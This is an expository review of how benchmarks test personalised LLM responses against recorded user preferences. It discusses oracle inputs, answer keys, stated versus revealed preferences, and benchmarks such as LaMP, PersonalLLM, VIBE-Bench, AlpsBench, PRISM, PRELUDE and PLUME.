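# Evaluating personalised LLM responses against known user preferences

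## What it means to test a response against a known preference

A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text in answer to a request. If it has no information about who is asking, it gives much the same answer to everyone. Personalisation means fitting the answer to the person. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) illustrates this with a question about gene editing. One user wants clinical figures, technical terms and a detailed account of the risks. Another would rather hear that the technique works like a smart eraser for mistakes in a DNA recipe. Both answers can be correct. A response is personalised if the model had information about the particular user when producing it, and generic if it did not.

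The simplest way to give a model information about a user is to put text in the prompt, such as a description of the user or samples of their past messages and ratings. Developers can also compress a user's history into a vector of numbers, train a small set of extra parameters for each user, or build a system that looks up the user's data while it works. Text matters most for testing because a person can read a description and check it.

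Testing a personalised response requires some idea of what the user wants. Researchers usually settle this in advance by attaching a preference annotation to each user in a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) and treating it as true. Some annotations come from real people, but many belong to artificial users whose preferences the benchmark's developers or a program made up. This report concerns users' preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) instead studies preferences a model may have of its own, by comparing the principles it endorses with the choices it makes.

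### Notation and three questions

Let x be the request and p the preference description that the model receives, a text saying what the user wants from responses. The response is then

y = model(x, p)

and leaving p empty gives the generic response. Let p* be the user's true preference. Nobody can inspect p* directly, so a benchmark puts its annotation in that place and computes a score, S(y, p*). Finally, U(y) is the user's own liking for the response. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, draw part of the same distinction when they use one symbol for a user's preferences and another for the estimate that a system builds from the user's data.

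Three questions follow, and they need separate names:

- Accuracy: is p close to p*?
- Compliance: does y satisfy p*?
- Liking: does the user prefer y to the alternatives?

Most published tests measure compliance. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. All 31 used offline tests, 18 with synthetic users and 17 with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. Two included studies with real end users.

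An accurate description of a user can still produce replies the user likes less, even when the description comes from the user. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and preference with 20 employees of one organisation. Their system inferred each person's communication style from 90 days of workplace messages and meeting transcripts, and the participants rated themselves on the same 92 questionnaire items. The two sets of ratings differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale. Participants then ranked three unlabelled replies to workplace scenarios. Replies built on the inferred profile took 42.5% of first places, generic replies 32.5%, and replies built on the participant's own self-ratings 25.0%. If the self-ratings are treated as the truth, the perfectly accurate profile produced the replies least often ranked first.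 The comparison is imperfect because the inferred profile also came with excerpts of real behaviour, and the model was writing in the participant's name rather than to the participant. But Shang and colleagues had expected that a person might accept a set of trait scores and still find the replies stilted.

### A worked example

Maya, an invented user, has told her assistant that she wants short answers. She means it, and the benchmark records the preference as "wants short answers". She then asks how to wash a down sleeping bag, and a good answer to that is long. She needs a front-loading machine, soap made for down and an extra rinse. She has to support the wet bag as she lifts it, because the weight of the soaked down can tear the inner seams. Then she has to dry it for hours on low heat, stopping now and then to break up the clumps.

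Suppose three assistants answer Maya. The first has the right description of her and tells her in two sentences to wash cool and tumble dry on low. The second has wrongly inferred that she likes thorough answers and gives the full instructions. The third has the right description but ignores it and also gives the full instructions.

| Description p | Response y | Is p close to p*? | Does y satisfy p*? | Does Maya prefer y? |
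|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wants short answers" | Two sentences | Yes | Yes | No, the bag comes out in lumps |
| "Wants thorough answers" | Full instructions | No | No | Yes |
| "Wants short answers" | Full instructions | Yes | No | Yes |

A benchmark that scores responses against the recorded preference ranks the two-sentence answer first, while Maya would rank it last. This example is harmless, but following a preference for short answers can also leave out information that a user badly needs.

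One could reply that the record was too crude, and that Maya's true preference was "short answers, unless I need steps to follow". This reply has merit. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) defines preferences separately for each user and each problem. Its example is a woman who wants technical vocabulary when she studies for a medical exam and plain words when she is the patient. Guan and colleagues also let a preference depend on the context and on the other qualities of the response, but they note that most studies hold it constant because a varying preference is hard to implement.

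More detailed records narrow the gap between S and U, but there is a limit to how detailed they can be. A record detailed enough to predict Maya's verdict on every possible response would amount to a list of her verdicts, which nobody has before she has read the responses. Any record short enough to write down leaves some gap, and the size of that gap has to be measured by experiment.

### How a record becomes a score

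Li and colleagues give a formula for S that shows what a score can register. Their record lists the attributes that matter for a request, such as jargon or empathy. Each attribute j has a value v that the user wants (low jargon, say) and a weight w for its importance, and the weights add up to one. A grader g marks the response on each attribute, up to a maximum of 5. The score is the weighted sum:

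S(y, p*) = w₁·g₁(y, v₁) + w₂·g₂(y, v₂) + …

Anything absent from the record has a weight of zero. If Maya's record contains only brevity, her score is the brevity grade, and the missing drying instructions don't lower it. Li and colleagues check correctness separately, which catches a wrong answer to a maths problem with a known solution but would not catch two true sentences about a sleeping bag that leave out most of what she needs.

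An LLM judge usually grades the response. In *CoPA* (2026), a benchmark for personalised question answering, the judge's prompt includes the user's profile, the question and the response, and the judge grades only whether the response complies with the profile. It returns 0 if the response violates the user's preference or ignores a high-priority requirement, 1 for a partial match, and 2 if the response "perfectly adapts to the user's constraints and preferences described in the profile".

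Some benchmarks also use a simulated user, a language model told to act or judge as a described person. In *PrefDisco*, the simulated user answers the assistant's questions truthfully but volunteers nothing more. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses one that continues the conversation, rates its progress on four scales and decides when to leave. Like a judge that reads a profile, a simulated user relies on a text about the person, so any mistake in that text carries over to the result.

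### Oracle input and answer key

A test can use a preference annotation in two ways. It can give the annotation to the model as oracle input, so that p = p*, and it can give it to the scorer as an answer key.

Researchers use oracle input to estimate how well a model could do if it knew the user perfectly. *FaST* (2025), a paper on learning preferences from limited data, includes a baseline in which GPT-4o reads the explicit user description that the other methods have to do without. *PrefDisco* goes further and builds the idea into its measurement scale. A model answers once with no information about the user (baseline), once after asking the user questions (discovery), and once with the full profile (oracle). The reported figure is

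100 × (S_discovery − S_baseline) / (S_oracle − S_baseline)

so that 0 means no better than generic and 100 means as good as the oracle. The oracle response gets 100 by definition. Researchers commonly call this an upper bound, which is loose even on the benchmark's own terms, since nothing in the formula prevents a response from scoring above 100. As a bound on U it has no standing at all, because U appears nowhere in the formula.

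The judge can receive oracle input too. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that score responses for particular users, Gemini 3 Flash was given the true grading criteria and picked the preferred response in 97.78% to 99.09% of cases, depending on the domain. The best existing reward model (a model trained to score responses) reached 75.94%. *Personalized RewardBench* takes the near-perfect result as proof that its preference distinctions are consistent and well defined. That is a fair reading, because the criteria are enough to recover the labels, but an oracle score cannot show whether the users would endorse those labels.

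A preference record can reasonably be used either as input to the model (oracle input) or as an answer key for the scorer. Oracle input lets evaluators distinguish a model that cannot find out what a user wants from one that cannot act on it. An answer key lets them score thousands of responses without recruiting anyone. A problem arises when the same record serves both purposes, because the test then computes S(model(x, p*), p*). If the record contains an error, the model follows the error and the scorer rewards it for doing so. A high score shows that the model can follow written instructions, as graded against those same instructions. This is useful to know, but the calculation does not include the user's opinion.

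Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tested responses against the known preferences of artificial users. They used 115,396 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous responses and vote for one, to estimate how much tastes vary for features such as length, tables, emoji and links. They then drew 100 artificial users from the estimated distribution, turned each user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 prompts with those instructions. They used the same tastes to score the answers. The predicted win rate over an answer without instructions was 68%. It was 49% under the average user's tastes, so the benefit was specific to the user whose tastes the instructions described.

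Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes, and they acknowledge the limits of this approach. Links account for 42% of the gain, more than any other feature. The scoring model credits a link whether or not it works, and some of the links that the instructions produced may be dead. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate would drop to 61%. A flaw in the scoring model, such as counting every link as good, can therefore shape the instructions and the responses, and then be measured as an improvement. Most of the advantage remains after the correction for links, but the researchers could make that correction only because they knew which flaw to look for.

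Hong and colleagues independently varied whether the assistant and the evaluator received a profile of the user. They used 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, with profiles that included details such as age band, region, device type and feedback habits. These profiles give background about a person rather than a list of preferences, but the same design can be used to test responses against known preferences. An evaluator without the profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator had the true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. The responses were identical in both cases, so giving the evaluator the profile raised the preference for personalised responses by 7.7 percentage points. A scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift, which suggests that much of it came from a real match between profile and user.

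Hong and colleagues compared the evaluator's verdicts with users' own preferences on 800 pairs of responses where usage logs indicated which one the user favoured. Giving the evaluator the user's profile raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. Because the users' choices came from outside the profile, this result gives some reason to trust the informed evaluator more. Even the informed evaluator preferred the generic response slightly more often than not.

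### Stated and revealed preferences

So far p* has stood for "what the user wants", which could mean at least two things. A stated preference is what a user says they want, for instance in a chatbot's custom-instructions box. A revealed preference is what the user's ratings or choices among actual responses show they favour. The distinction comes from economics and marketing. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of that literature, stated preferences lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences reflect context and trade-offs.

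In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) apply the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to AI responses. They use PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how much qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety mattered to them, and then scored responses from 21 models. The first ratings are stated preferences. To infer revealed preferences, the researchers compare the scores each person gave to different responses to the same request, and estimate how much the score rises or falls with a given feature, such as length.

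A person's stated preference and the preference inferred from their ratings can disagree for several reasons, which have different consequences for a benchmark. People may lack insight into what drives their judgements, in which case their statements make a poor answer key. Or the statement may be sound and the measurement wrong, because "informative" describes a reader's impression, which a count of words or facts may not capture. Preferences may also shift with the request, as Maya's does. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so a survey and a rating task can draw different but sincere answers from the same person.

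A vote records one reaction on one occasion, so revealed preferences can't simply be treated as the true ones. Fradkin and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation in their Arena data came from lasting differences between people and how much came from the same people wanting different things from one comparison to the next. In their calculations, they assume that each user's tastes stay fixed across prompts.

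## Where benchmarks get the preferences they treat as true

Fradkin and colleagues estimated their artificial users' tastes from real votes. Other developers get preference annotations by collecting what a person has written, combining the scores of existing reward models, having a language model invent a user, applying a psychological theory, reading old chat logs, or asking people directly.

### The user's own past writing

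An early and still common approach treats a user's past writing as the record of what they want. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) defines a user's profile as a list of past inputs, each paired with the output the user produced or approved. For a journalist, the input is an article and the output is its headline. The researchers withhold one headline, give the model the article and some of the journalist's earlier articles and headlines, and measure how close the model's headline is to the real one. One version of the test withholds the user's most recent items, so the model has to predict later behaviour from earlier behaviour.

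LaMP has seven tasks. In three, the model predicts a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give a product. In the other four, it writes headlines, research paper titles, email subject lines or tweets. Salemi and colleagues score these texts with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's. Three years later, *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) still describes LaMP as the standard testbed for personalisation through the prompt.

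One major advantage of the record is that a real person wrote the text. The user's own drafts are a sensible target when the model is drafting something in the user's name, but a poor one when the user will only read the response. For example, a lawyer who writes dense contracts may want a plain answer about her sore knee, and her contracts wouldn't show that. The definition of a profile also allows outputs that the user only approved, but all four writing tasks use text that the users wrote.

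A headline is an imperfect record even of a journalist's writing taste because, as Salemi and colleagues point out, the journalist also has to represent the article faithfully and appeal to readers. Each article also has only one target headline, so another that the journalist would happily have used can score badly because it shares few words with the published one.

Word overlap can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the user. On the email task, a small fine-tuned model scored 0.379 without any examples, 0.473 with one random item from anyone's profile, and 0.486 with one random item from the right user's profile. Choosing the user's email with the most similar wording raised the score to 0.586. Almost half of the total gain therefore came from adding any email at all. Some of the rest may come from emails in the same thread, which often share a subject line. A good LaMP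 score is evidence that a model can use someone's history to predict what they wrote, but it doesn't measure what they would like to read.

### Reward models standing in for users

A reward model can score any response, whereas a user's past writing supplies only one correct answer per request, so reward models are an attractive substitute for users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) built the artificial users in *PersonalLLM* from ten public reward models. They expected the models to agree when one response is plainly bad but to differ over which of several good responses is best, and they used that disagreement to give the users different tastes.

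Artificial user i scores response y to request x with a weighted sum:

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁·RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y)

Here RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models, and the ten weights belong to the user. Suppose there are only two reward models. The first gives response A 8 points and response B 5, while the second gives A 2 points and B 6. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.2, so prefers A. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 scores A at 3.8 and B at 5.7, so prefers B.

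Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its parameter, α, controls how much the users differ. A very small α puts nearly all of a user's weight on a single reward model, while a large one spreads each user's weight roughly equally across the models, so the users all want much the same things. The main experiments use 1,000 users with α set to 0.05.

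The dataset contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong models. The artificial users disagreed enough that the most popular response won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts. For comparison, the researchers had one reward model judge on behalf of 1,000 characters from PersonaHub, a public collection of a billion one-sentence character descriptions. With that method, one response won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts.

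Zollo and colleagues also put survey questions to their artificial users and compared the spread of answers with that of the US public. The match was 0.839 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than for any language model in the study that introduced the test. This is evidence that the artificial users resemble the public as a group, but it cannot show that any one of them resembles a person. If half of the public and half of the artificial users choose each of two answers to a question, the match is perfect, whichever individuals are on each side.

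If all ten reward models score response A above response B, so does every artificial user, because each user's score is a weighted average of the models' scores with no negative weights. Developers usually train reward models on the pooled judgements of many people, so a taste that is rare among those people may be missing from all ten models, and no choice of weights can add it.

A higher score on PersonalLLM does not necessarily mean better personalisation either. When the researchers gave a small model examples from a user's history, its score rose even if the examples were the user's least favourite responses, falsely labelled as ones the user had liked. All eight responses came from stronger models, so any of them gave the small model something better to imitate. Responses the user had actually ranked first helped most, and only that extra improvement can count as personalisation.

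The tastes of an artificial user of this kind exist only as ten numbers, so a developer cannot give the model a written description of what the user wants. The benchmark suits a narrower purpose, comparing methods for learning an unknown taste from examples. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely depict human behaviour. They liken the benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which programs had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog. Few people need that done, but methods that improved results on ImageNet also improved results on useful tasks. The paper's experiments do not include people, so it remains untested there whether progress on artificial users carries over to people in the same way.

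### Preferences that a language model makes up

Many benchmarks start with a character sketch and have a language model fill in the rest. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) sampled 150 candidate sketches from PersonaHub, expanded them into profiles, and generated 12 life events and 12 preferences for each user. It kept 10 preferences per user after plausibility checks by people and a language model.

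A preference can pass such checks and be called "human-verified" even if no one has ever held it. For *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), raters saw a character profile, a situation and a generated preference, and marked the preference as usable, borderline or unusable. To be marked usable, a preference had to be coherent, relevant to the activity and suitable for training or testing an assistant.

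Inventing preferences gives the developer complete control over them, including when they change. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a language model writes each user's preferences and a plan of 10 to 14 conversations that specifies when a preference will change. A program can then look up the correct value at any point. Nobody has such a timetable for real people, so scripted users are useful for testing whether a system notices a change. But because the changes are scripted, a system's success is little evidence of how often real tastes shift or how clearly people signal it.

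### Preferences deduced from psychology

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented users, but it takes the link between the user and the preference from psychological research. It is designed to test a case that most benchmarks leave out, in which nothing in the user's history resembles the preference. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot about football and deadlines reveals something about their personality, which may affect what kind of comfort they would welcome after a bad day. But a search of their messages for anything about comfort would find nothing.

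Jiang and colleagues' benchmark has 12,239 dialogues and 3,504 personas, four for each of 876 occupations. Each persona is high on one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards strong and lasting negative emotions) and low on one or two others. Language models wrote each persona's job, hobbies and past chats, which show the trait without naming it. The researchers decided which of eight strategies for managing emotions were allowed for each trait. GPT-5-mini then wrote a distressing event, chose one of the allowed strategies and used it to write a supportive reply, which serves as the reference.

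In the main task, a model reads two to four of the past chats and the distressing event, then must reply using the same strategy. In a second task, it judges whether the persona's job matches their leisure interests, which tests inference about a person but involves no preference about responses.

People checked all 128 cases in the test set. Three doctoral students answered multiple-choice questions about each persona using only the chats. All three answered the same eight cases, where they agreed well, and then split the other 120. A fourth annotator settled disagreements, and the researchers revised six ambiguous passages. These checks confirm that a reader can recover the intended traits from the chats, but they cannot confirm that the persona would welcome the assigned strategy, because the personas are not real people.

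The main results, averaged over six models for each method, were as follows.

| What the model had to go on | Chose the assigned strategy | Judged the job match correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No user history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| All the past chats | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| A summary of the past chats | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Passages retrieved for similar meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the training personas | 18.0% | 84.0% |

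Information about the user barely helped with the main task, and giving a model all the chats made it slightly worse. Fine-tuning produced the replies closest in wording to the reference texts, scoring 9.1 on the overlap measure BLEU-4, compared with 3.1 for models with no history. Yet the fine-tuned models chose the assigned strategy less often than models given no information about the user. Benchmarks that measure personalisation by overlap with a reference text, as LaMP does, can therefore be misleading.

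The researchers added an explicit statement of the preference to the history, such as the user saying they like to handle emotions through reappraisal (finding a different way to look at the situation). Fine-tuned models then chose the assigned strategy every time. But when the researchers supplied everything except the rule connecting trait to strategy, accuracy reached only 57% for one model and 68% for another.

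### From a population to one person

That rule is also the weakest part of the record. It assigns all 713 personas high in neuroticism either avoidance or suppression (pushing unwanted thoughts out of mind), and never problem-solving or support from friends. Jiang and colleagues say they designed the rule to be clean and unambiguous, but psychologists find only moderate links between personality and how people manage their emotions.

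A calculation shows how little a moderate link settles about one person. Suppose that the correlation between a trait and the use of some strategy is 0.3, and that both follow a bell curve. The chance that someone above average on the trait is also above average in using the strategy is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 0.60

With no correlation, the chance would be 0.50. It rises to about 0.74 for someone two standard deviations above average on the trait (roughly the top 2% of the population). An answer key that assigns the strategy to everyone with the trait would be wrong about many of them.

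Even if the correlation were perfect, what people do may differ from what they want. Someone who habitually pushes worries away may want help breaking the habit. Psychologists have linked a related habit, hiding one's emotions, to greater mental effort and strain on the body. A model that encourages an anxious user to talk to a friend gets no credit on this benchmark, but a real anxious user might prefer that reply. Some of the replies that received low scores in the table could therefore be good advice. Still, the reference replies averaged more than 4 out of 5 on criteria that included helpfulness and psychological appropriateness. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them, after the researchers had found that its scores agreed strongly with an expert's.

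Jiang and colleagues accept that their rule is not a fact about individuals. They recommend using it as a weak starting assumption about a new user and letting anything the user says override it. An assistant in use could do that, but the scorer can't, because it needs one correct strategy for each case and has no user to correct it. A correlation across a population can therefore justify a first guess about someone but can't serve as the truth about them. VIBE-Bench can fairly measure only whether a model discovers and applies a rule that the benchmark's developers chose.

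### Labels from real conversations

Chat logs let a benchmark use real users instead of invented ones. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between chatbots and about 90,000 real users. They argue that dialogues written by language models are too alike and too explicit, whereas real users often leave their preferences unstated. The benchmark contains 2,500 conversations of 6 to 249 turns.

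The labels are interpretations of real conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted "memories", which are statements about the user, from each conversation and labelled each memory as explicit or implicit. The researchers kept only users with at least one implicit memory to make the test harder. GPT-5.2 then wrote test questions and reference answers based on the memories. Two annotators checked everything independently, and another round of review settled their disagreements.

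Xiao and colleagues measure the overlap between two sets of memories with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a set omits items or adds extra ones. When two annotators identified memories in the same conversation, their sets scored 0.763 against each other. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.674 against the final labels. The procedures differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the models fall short partly because even careful readers do not always agree on what a conversation shows about the user.

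In this test, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the memories, judged the models' answers and was also one of the models tested. It led GPT-5.2 by only 0.002, so any advantage from these roles may have been small, but the ranking at the top deserves little weight.

Annotators can confirm that a label follows from what the user typed, but nobody asked the users whether they agreed with it. Someone who requests three short poems may like short poems, or may have had a small greeting card to fill. A user may also be pretending. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a middle-aged professional who once role-played as a student, and whose CV should not describe a student. They tested seven systems that store memories about a user and supply them to GPT-4.1-mini. The best system raised the model's score for following preferences from 50% to 79%, but all seven made the model worse at telling facts about the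 user from fiction. It passed 26% of those tests without a memory system and at most 22% with one.

Other developers use records of behaviour outside chat. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) infers preferences from real people's activity on online platforms. To protect privacy, it pools data from about ten users with similar interests and creates synthetic users from the pool. The behaviour is realistic, but no label belongs to a single real person who could confirm it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) takes its labels from decisions that real people made in public, including the direction and size of each decision. These labels are hard to dispute as records of what people decided, but a decision is weak evidence of what sort of answer that person would like from an assistant.

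### Asking people

The most direct source is the user. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset that Chen and colleagues analysed. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. Besides giving the survey ratings of how much various qualities mattered to them, they described in their own words how an AI model should behave. The instructions invited them to say how its behaviour should change between contexts, such as professional help and storytelling.

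The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with the models: two about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each later turn. Afterwards, participants rated their reasons for choosing that model and described their ideal conversation. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

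The survey answers and the later ratings are only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual preferences". They avoid "revealed preferences" because economists use that term for the assumptions that let them infer a preference from a choice.

Like an Arena vote, a PRISM rating records one reaction on one occasion, and extending it to other responses takes care. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not dominate the ratings and participants would not tire. Some models exceeded this limit, and the median response in Chen and colleagues' analysis had 57 words. If Maya had asked PRISM's models about her sleeping bag, she would probably have received several short answers, so her ratings could not have shown that she needed a long one.

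The conversations also lean towards contested topics, because Kirk and colleagues wanted to study disagreement between people and cultures. Of the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, 61% were about values or controversies. The researchers recruited widely, but the participants all spoke English and the sample skews towards white, Western and educated people. Rating on a 100-point slider adds some noise, because it takes more thought than picking a winner and two people may mean different things by the same score.

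The ratings cover only the responses that participants saw. To score a new response, a developer can train a model to predict how the person would rate it, but this puts a reward model back in place of the user. The developer can instead ask the person again, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original participants two years later.

The table compares the sources by who decided what the user wants, whether a real person could object, and whether the record can show the user wanting different things on different occasions.

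| Source of the preference | Who fixed the truth | Can a person contradict it? | Does it vary with context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past writing, as in LaMP | The user, by writing the text | The writer could, but the test does not ask | Yes, each input has its own target |
| Combined reward models, as in PersonalLLM | The researchers, by drawing random weights | No | Partly: scores depend on the request, but the weights stay fixed |
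| A language model's invention, as in *Towards Natural Personalization* | A language model, with checks for plausibility | No | Only if the developers script a change |
| Psychological theory, as in VIBE-Bench | The researchers' rule and GPT-5-mini's choice within it | No | Partly: the strategy suits the event, but the trait limits the options |
| Real conversations, as in AlpsBench | A language model and two annotators | The user could, but nobody asked | Partly: new conversations can update the record |
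| Self-reports and ratings, as in PRISM | The participant | Yes, through their own ratings or a follow-up study | The ratings do; the survey answers are general, though participants could describe exceptions |

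## Giving a model the true description: results with artificial users

A developer who invents a user knows that user's preferences exactly, so the developer can give them to a model and measure how much they help. The benchmarks PRELUDE, PLUME and CUPID all do this. The model normally must infer the preferences from the user's past behaviour, but in the oracle condition it receives them.

### Learning from a user's edits

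Users often correct an assistant's draft of an email or summary before using it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built PRELUDE to test whether a model can learn a user's preferences from these corrections.

PRELUDE's artificial user has a hidden preference for each kind of source document. For example, the user wants news summaries written as playful stories for young children, and Wikipedia summaries as brief bullet points. There are five kinds of document for summaries and four for emails, and the model does not know which kind it has. Each of the 200 rounds works as follows:

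1. The model reads a document and writes a draft.
2. GPT-4, acting as the user, checks whether the draft satisfies the hidden preference.
3. If the draft passes, GPT-4 leaves it alone. If it fails, GPT-4 rewrites it to fit the preference.
4. The cost of the round is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-4 inserted, deleted or replaced.

Gao and colleagues added the check because GPT-4 always made changes when they asked it to edit directly, even if the draft already satisfied the preference.

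Their method, CIPHER, has a language model write a short description of the preference that would explain each edit. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the one or five most similar earlier documents and puts the descriptions from those rounds into the prompt, merging them if there are several.

Gao and colleagues' design explicitly assumes that the user will make the fewest possible edits if the model infers the hidden preference correctly. They included the oracle condition partly to check this. When the model had no information about the user, the user made an average of 241 token changes per summary and 156 per email. With the true preference in the prompt, these averages fell to 33 and 9. With CIPHER's best versions, they were 165 and 42.

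A completely accurate description helped a great deal, but the results for partly accurate ones are less clear. Gao and colleagues counted an inferred description as accurate if it was closer in meaning to the right hidden preference than to the preference for any other kind of document. Of the four versions of CIPHER they tested, the most accurate produced the drafts that needed the most editing in both tasks. For emails, the least accurate version, which was right 36% of the time, produced the drafts that needed the least. The amount of editing varied widely over only three runs, so chance may explain the order, but the results give no sign that more accurate descriptions led to better drafts.

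A wrong description of the user can also be worse than none. One method inferred a single preference from the first five rounds and applied it to every later document. Its summaries needed 326 token changes each, compared with 241 for a model given no information about the user.

Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. Seven evaluators compared summaries against a preference they were given, and chose CIPHER's summary over the oracle's 23.7% of the time. Three other people edited summaries to fit a given preference, and left 76.7% of the oracle's summaries and 60% of CIPHER's unchanged. Both groups were judging for an imaginary reader, so the checks measure how well the summaries fit a stated preference rather than whether the people themselves liked them. Even so, the three editors changed almost a quarter of the summaries that the model had written from the correct description.

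### How PLUME changed the test

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) based PLUME on their critique of PRELUDE in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. They first objected to PRELUDE's preferences because some form of "short" appears in four of the five summary lists, "clear" describes how models write anyway, and it is hard to tell whether a summary contains "skillful foreshadowing".

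They also found that editing lets the model's mistakes influence the user. In their example, the user wants a summary about hot dogs written for young children, but the model has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer format. The simulated user makes the wording childlike but keeps the format. A model learning from that edit could infer that the user likes the format.

The two measures also had problems. Two haikus about hot dogs, written from the same prompt, were 17 token changes apart, while one of them was only 16 changes from a plain sentence. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran PRELUDE's email task, an empty description scored 0.25 for accuracy and the descriptions from their own method scored 0.01. Yet the emails written from their method's descriptions needed only 14 token changes, compared with 48 for the empty description.

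PLUME keeps the same kinds of document but assigns a separate artificial user to each, and the model is told which user it is writing for. Every user has four preferences, which the researchers chose to be distinct from one another and unlike a model's default style. The user for encyclopaedia articles, for instance, wants summaries that rhyme, use modern slang, use semicolons where possible and take the form of a screenplay. GPT-4o plays the user and writes its own version of each summary or email from the source, so the model learns from finished examples instead of edits.

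GPT-4o also provides both of the main scores:

- **Preference similarity** compares the inferred description with the true list, from 0 (not at all similar) to 4 (extremely similar).
- **Preference match** compares the finished text with each true preference, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly exhibits it), and takes the average.

Suppose a summary of an encyclopaedia article clearly rhymes and uses slang (+2 each), gives no evidence either way on semicolons (0) and is clearly not written as a screenplay (−2). Its match score is (2 + 2 + 0 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The score does not measure whether the summary is faithful to the article or leaves out something important.

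### The correlation between accuracy and writing

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wanted a benchmark in which writing quality increases with the accuracy of the description of a user's preferences. To test this, they formed every possible subset of each user's true preferences, from none to all of them, so a list of four gives 16 subsets. A model wrote from each subset, and they calculated the correlation between the accuracy of the description and the quality of the writing. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

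| Measures compared | PRELUDE | PLUME |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy measure and edit distance | −0.43 | 0.01 |
| Preference similarity and preference match | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The original correlation is negative because a lower edit distance is better. Its magnitude is almost the same as the 0.42 that the new scores give on PRELUDE, so the new scores alone did not strengthen the relationship. Having the user write from scratch raised the correlation only to 0.46. Most of the rise to 0.73 came with PLUME's new preference lists. This makes sense because PRELUDE's generic emails already averaged 0.86 on the match score and had little room to improve, while PLUME's averaged −0.91.

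The 0.73 reflects a real effect. GPT-4o scores the finished text, so a model that ignored its instructions would get a poor match score even if the description was accurate. But two features of the calculation limit the conclusions it supports.

None of the descriptions contained anything false. They differed only in how many of the true preferences they included, so the correlation between similarity and match score mostly shows that a model given four of the true preferences follows more of them than a model given one. Description length alone correlated with the match score at 0.71, almost as strongly as similarity did. The experiment did not test descriptions that are wrong or include preferences the user does not have.

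The other is that both scores depend on the true list: similarity measures how close the description is to it, and match measures how close the text is. If the list misdescribed a real person, the two scores would still rise together. GPT-4o also makes both judgements, so any peculiarity in how it interprets a phrase such as "use imagery" can affect both.

The 0.73 correlation is between two scores that GPT-4o produced, and the human evidence for PLUME comes from 16 people comparing writing methods. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) nevertheless reuses the match score and says it correlates well with human judgements.

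### Descriptions against examples

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also proposed PROSE, a new way of inferring descriptions. It begins with a draft based on what the model has inferred so far, then adds two steps to CIPHER's approach.

The first is refinement, in which the model compares its draft with the user's own text, changes the description to account for the differences, and writes a new draft from the new description. It repeats this up to five times. For a user who wanted archaic language, personification, questions and answers, and the style of a podcast, the model began with "a poetic and narrative style". By the second attempt, it had found the podcast format. By the fifth, it had also added an instruction to "conclude with harmony and enlightenment", which was not among the user's preferences.

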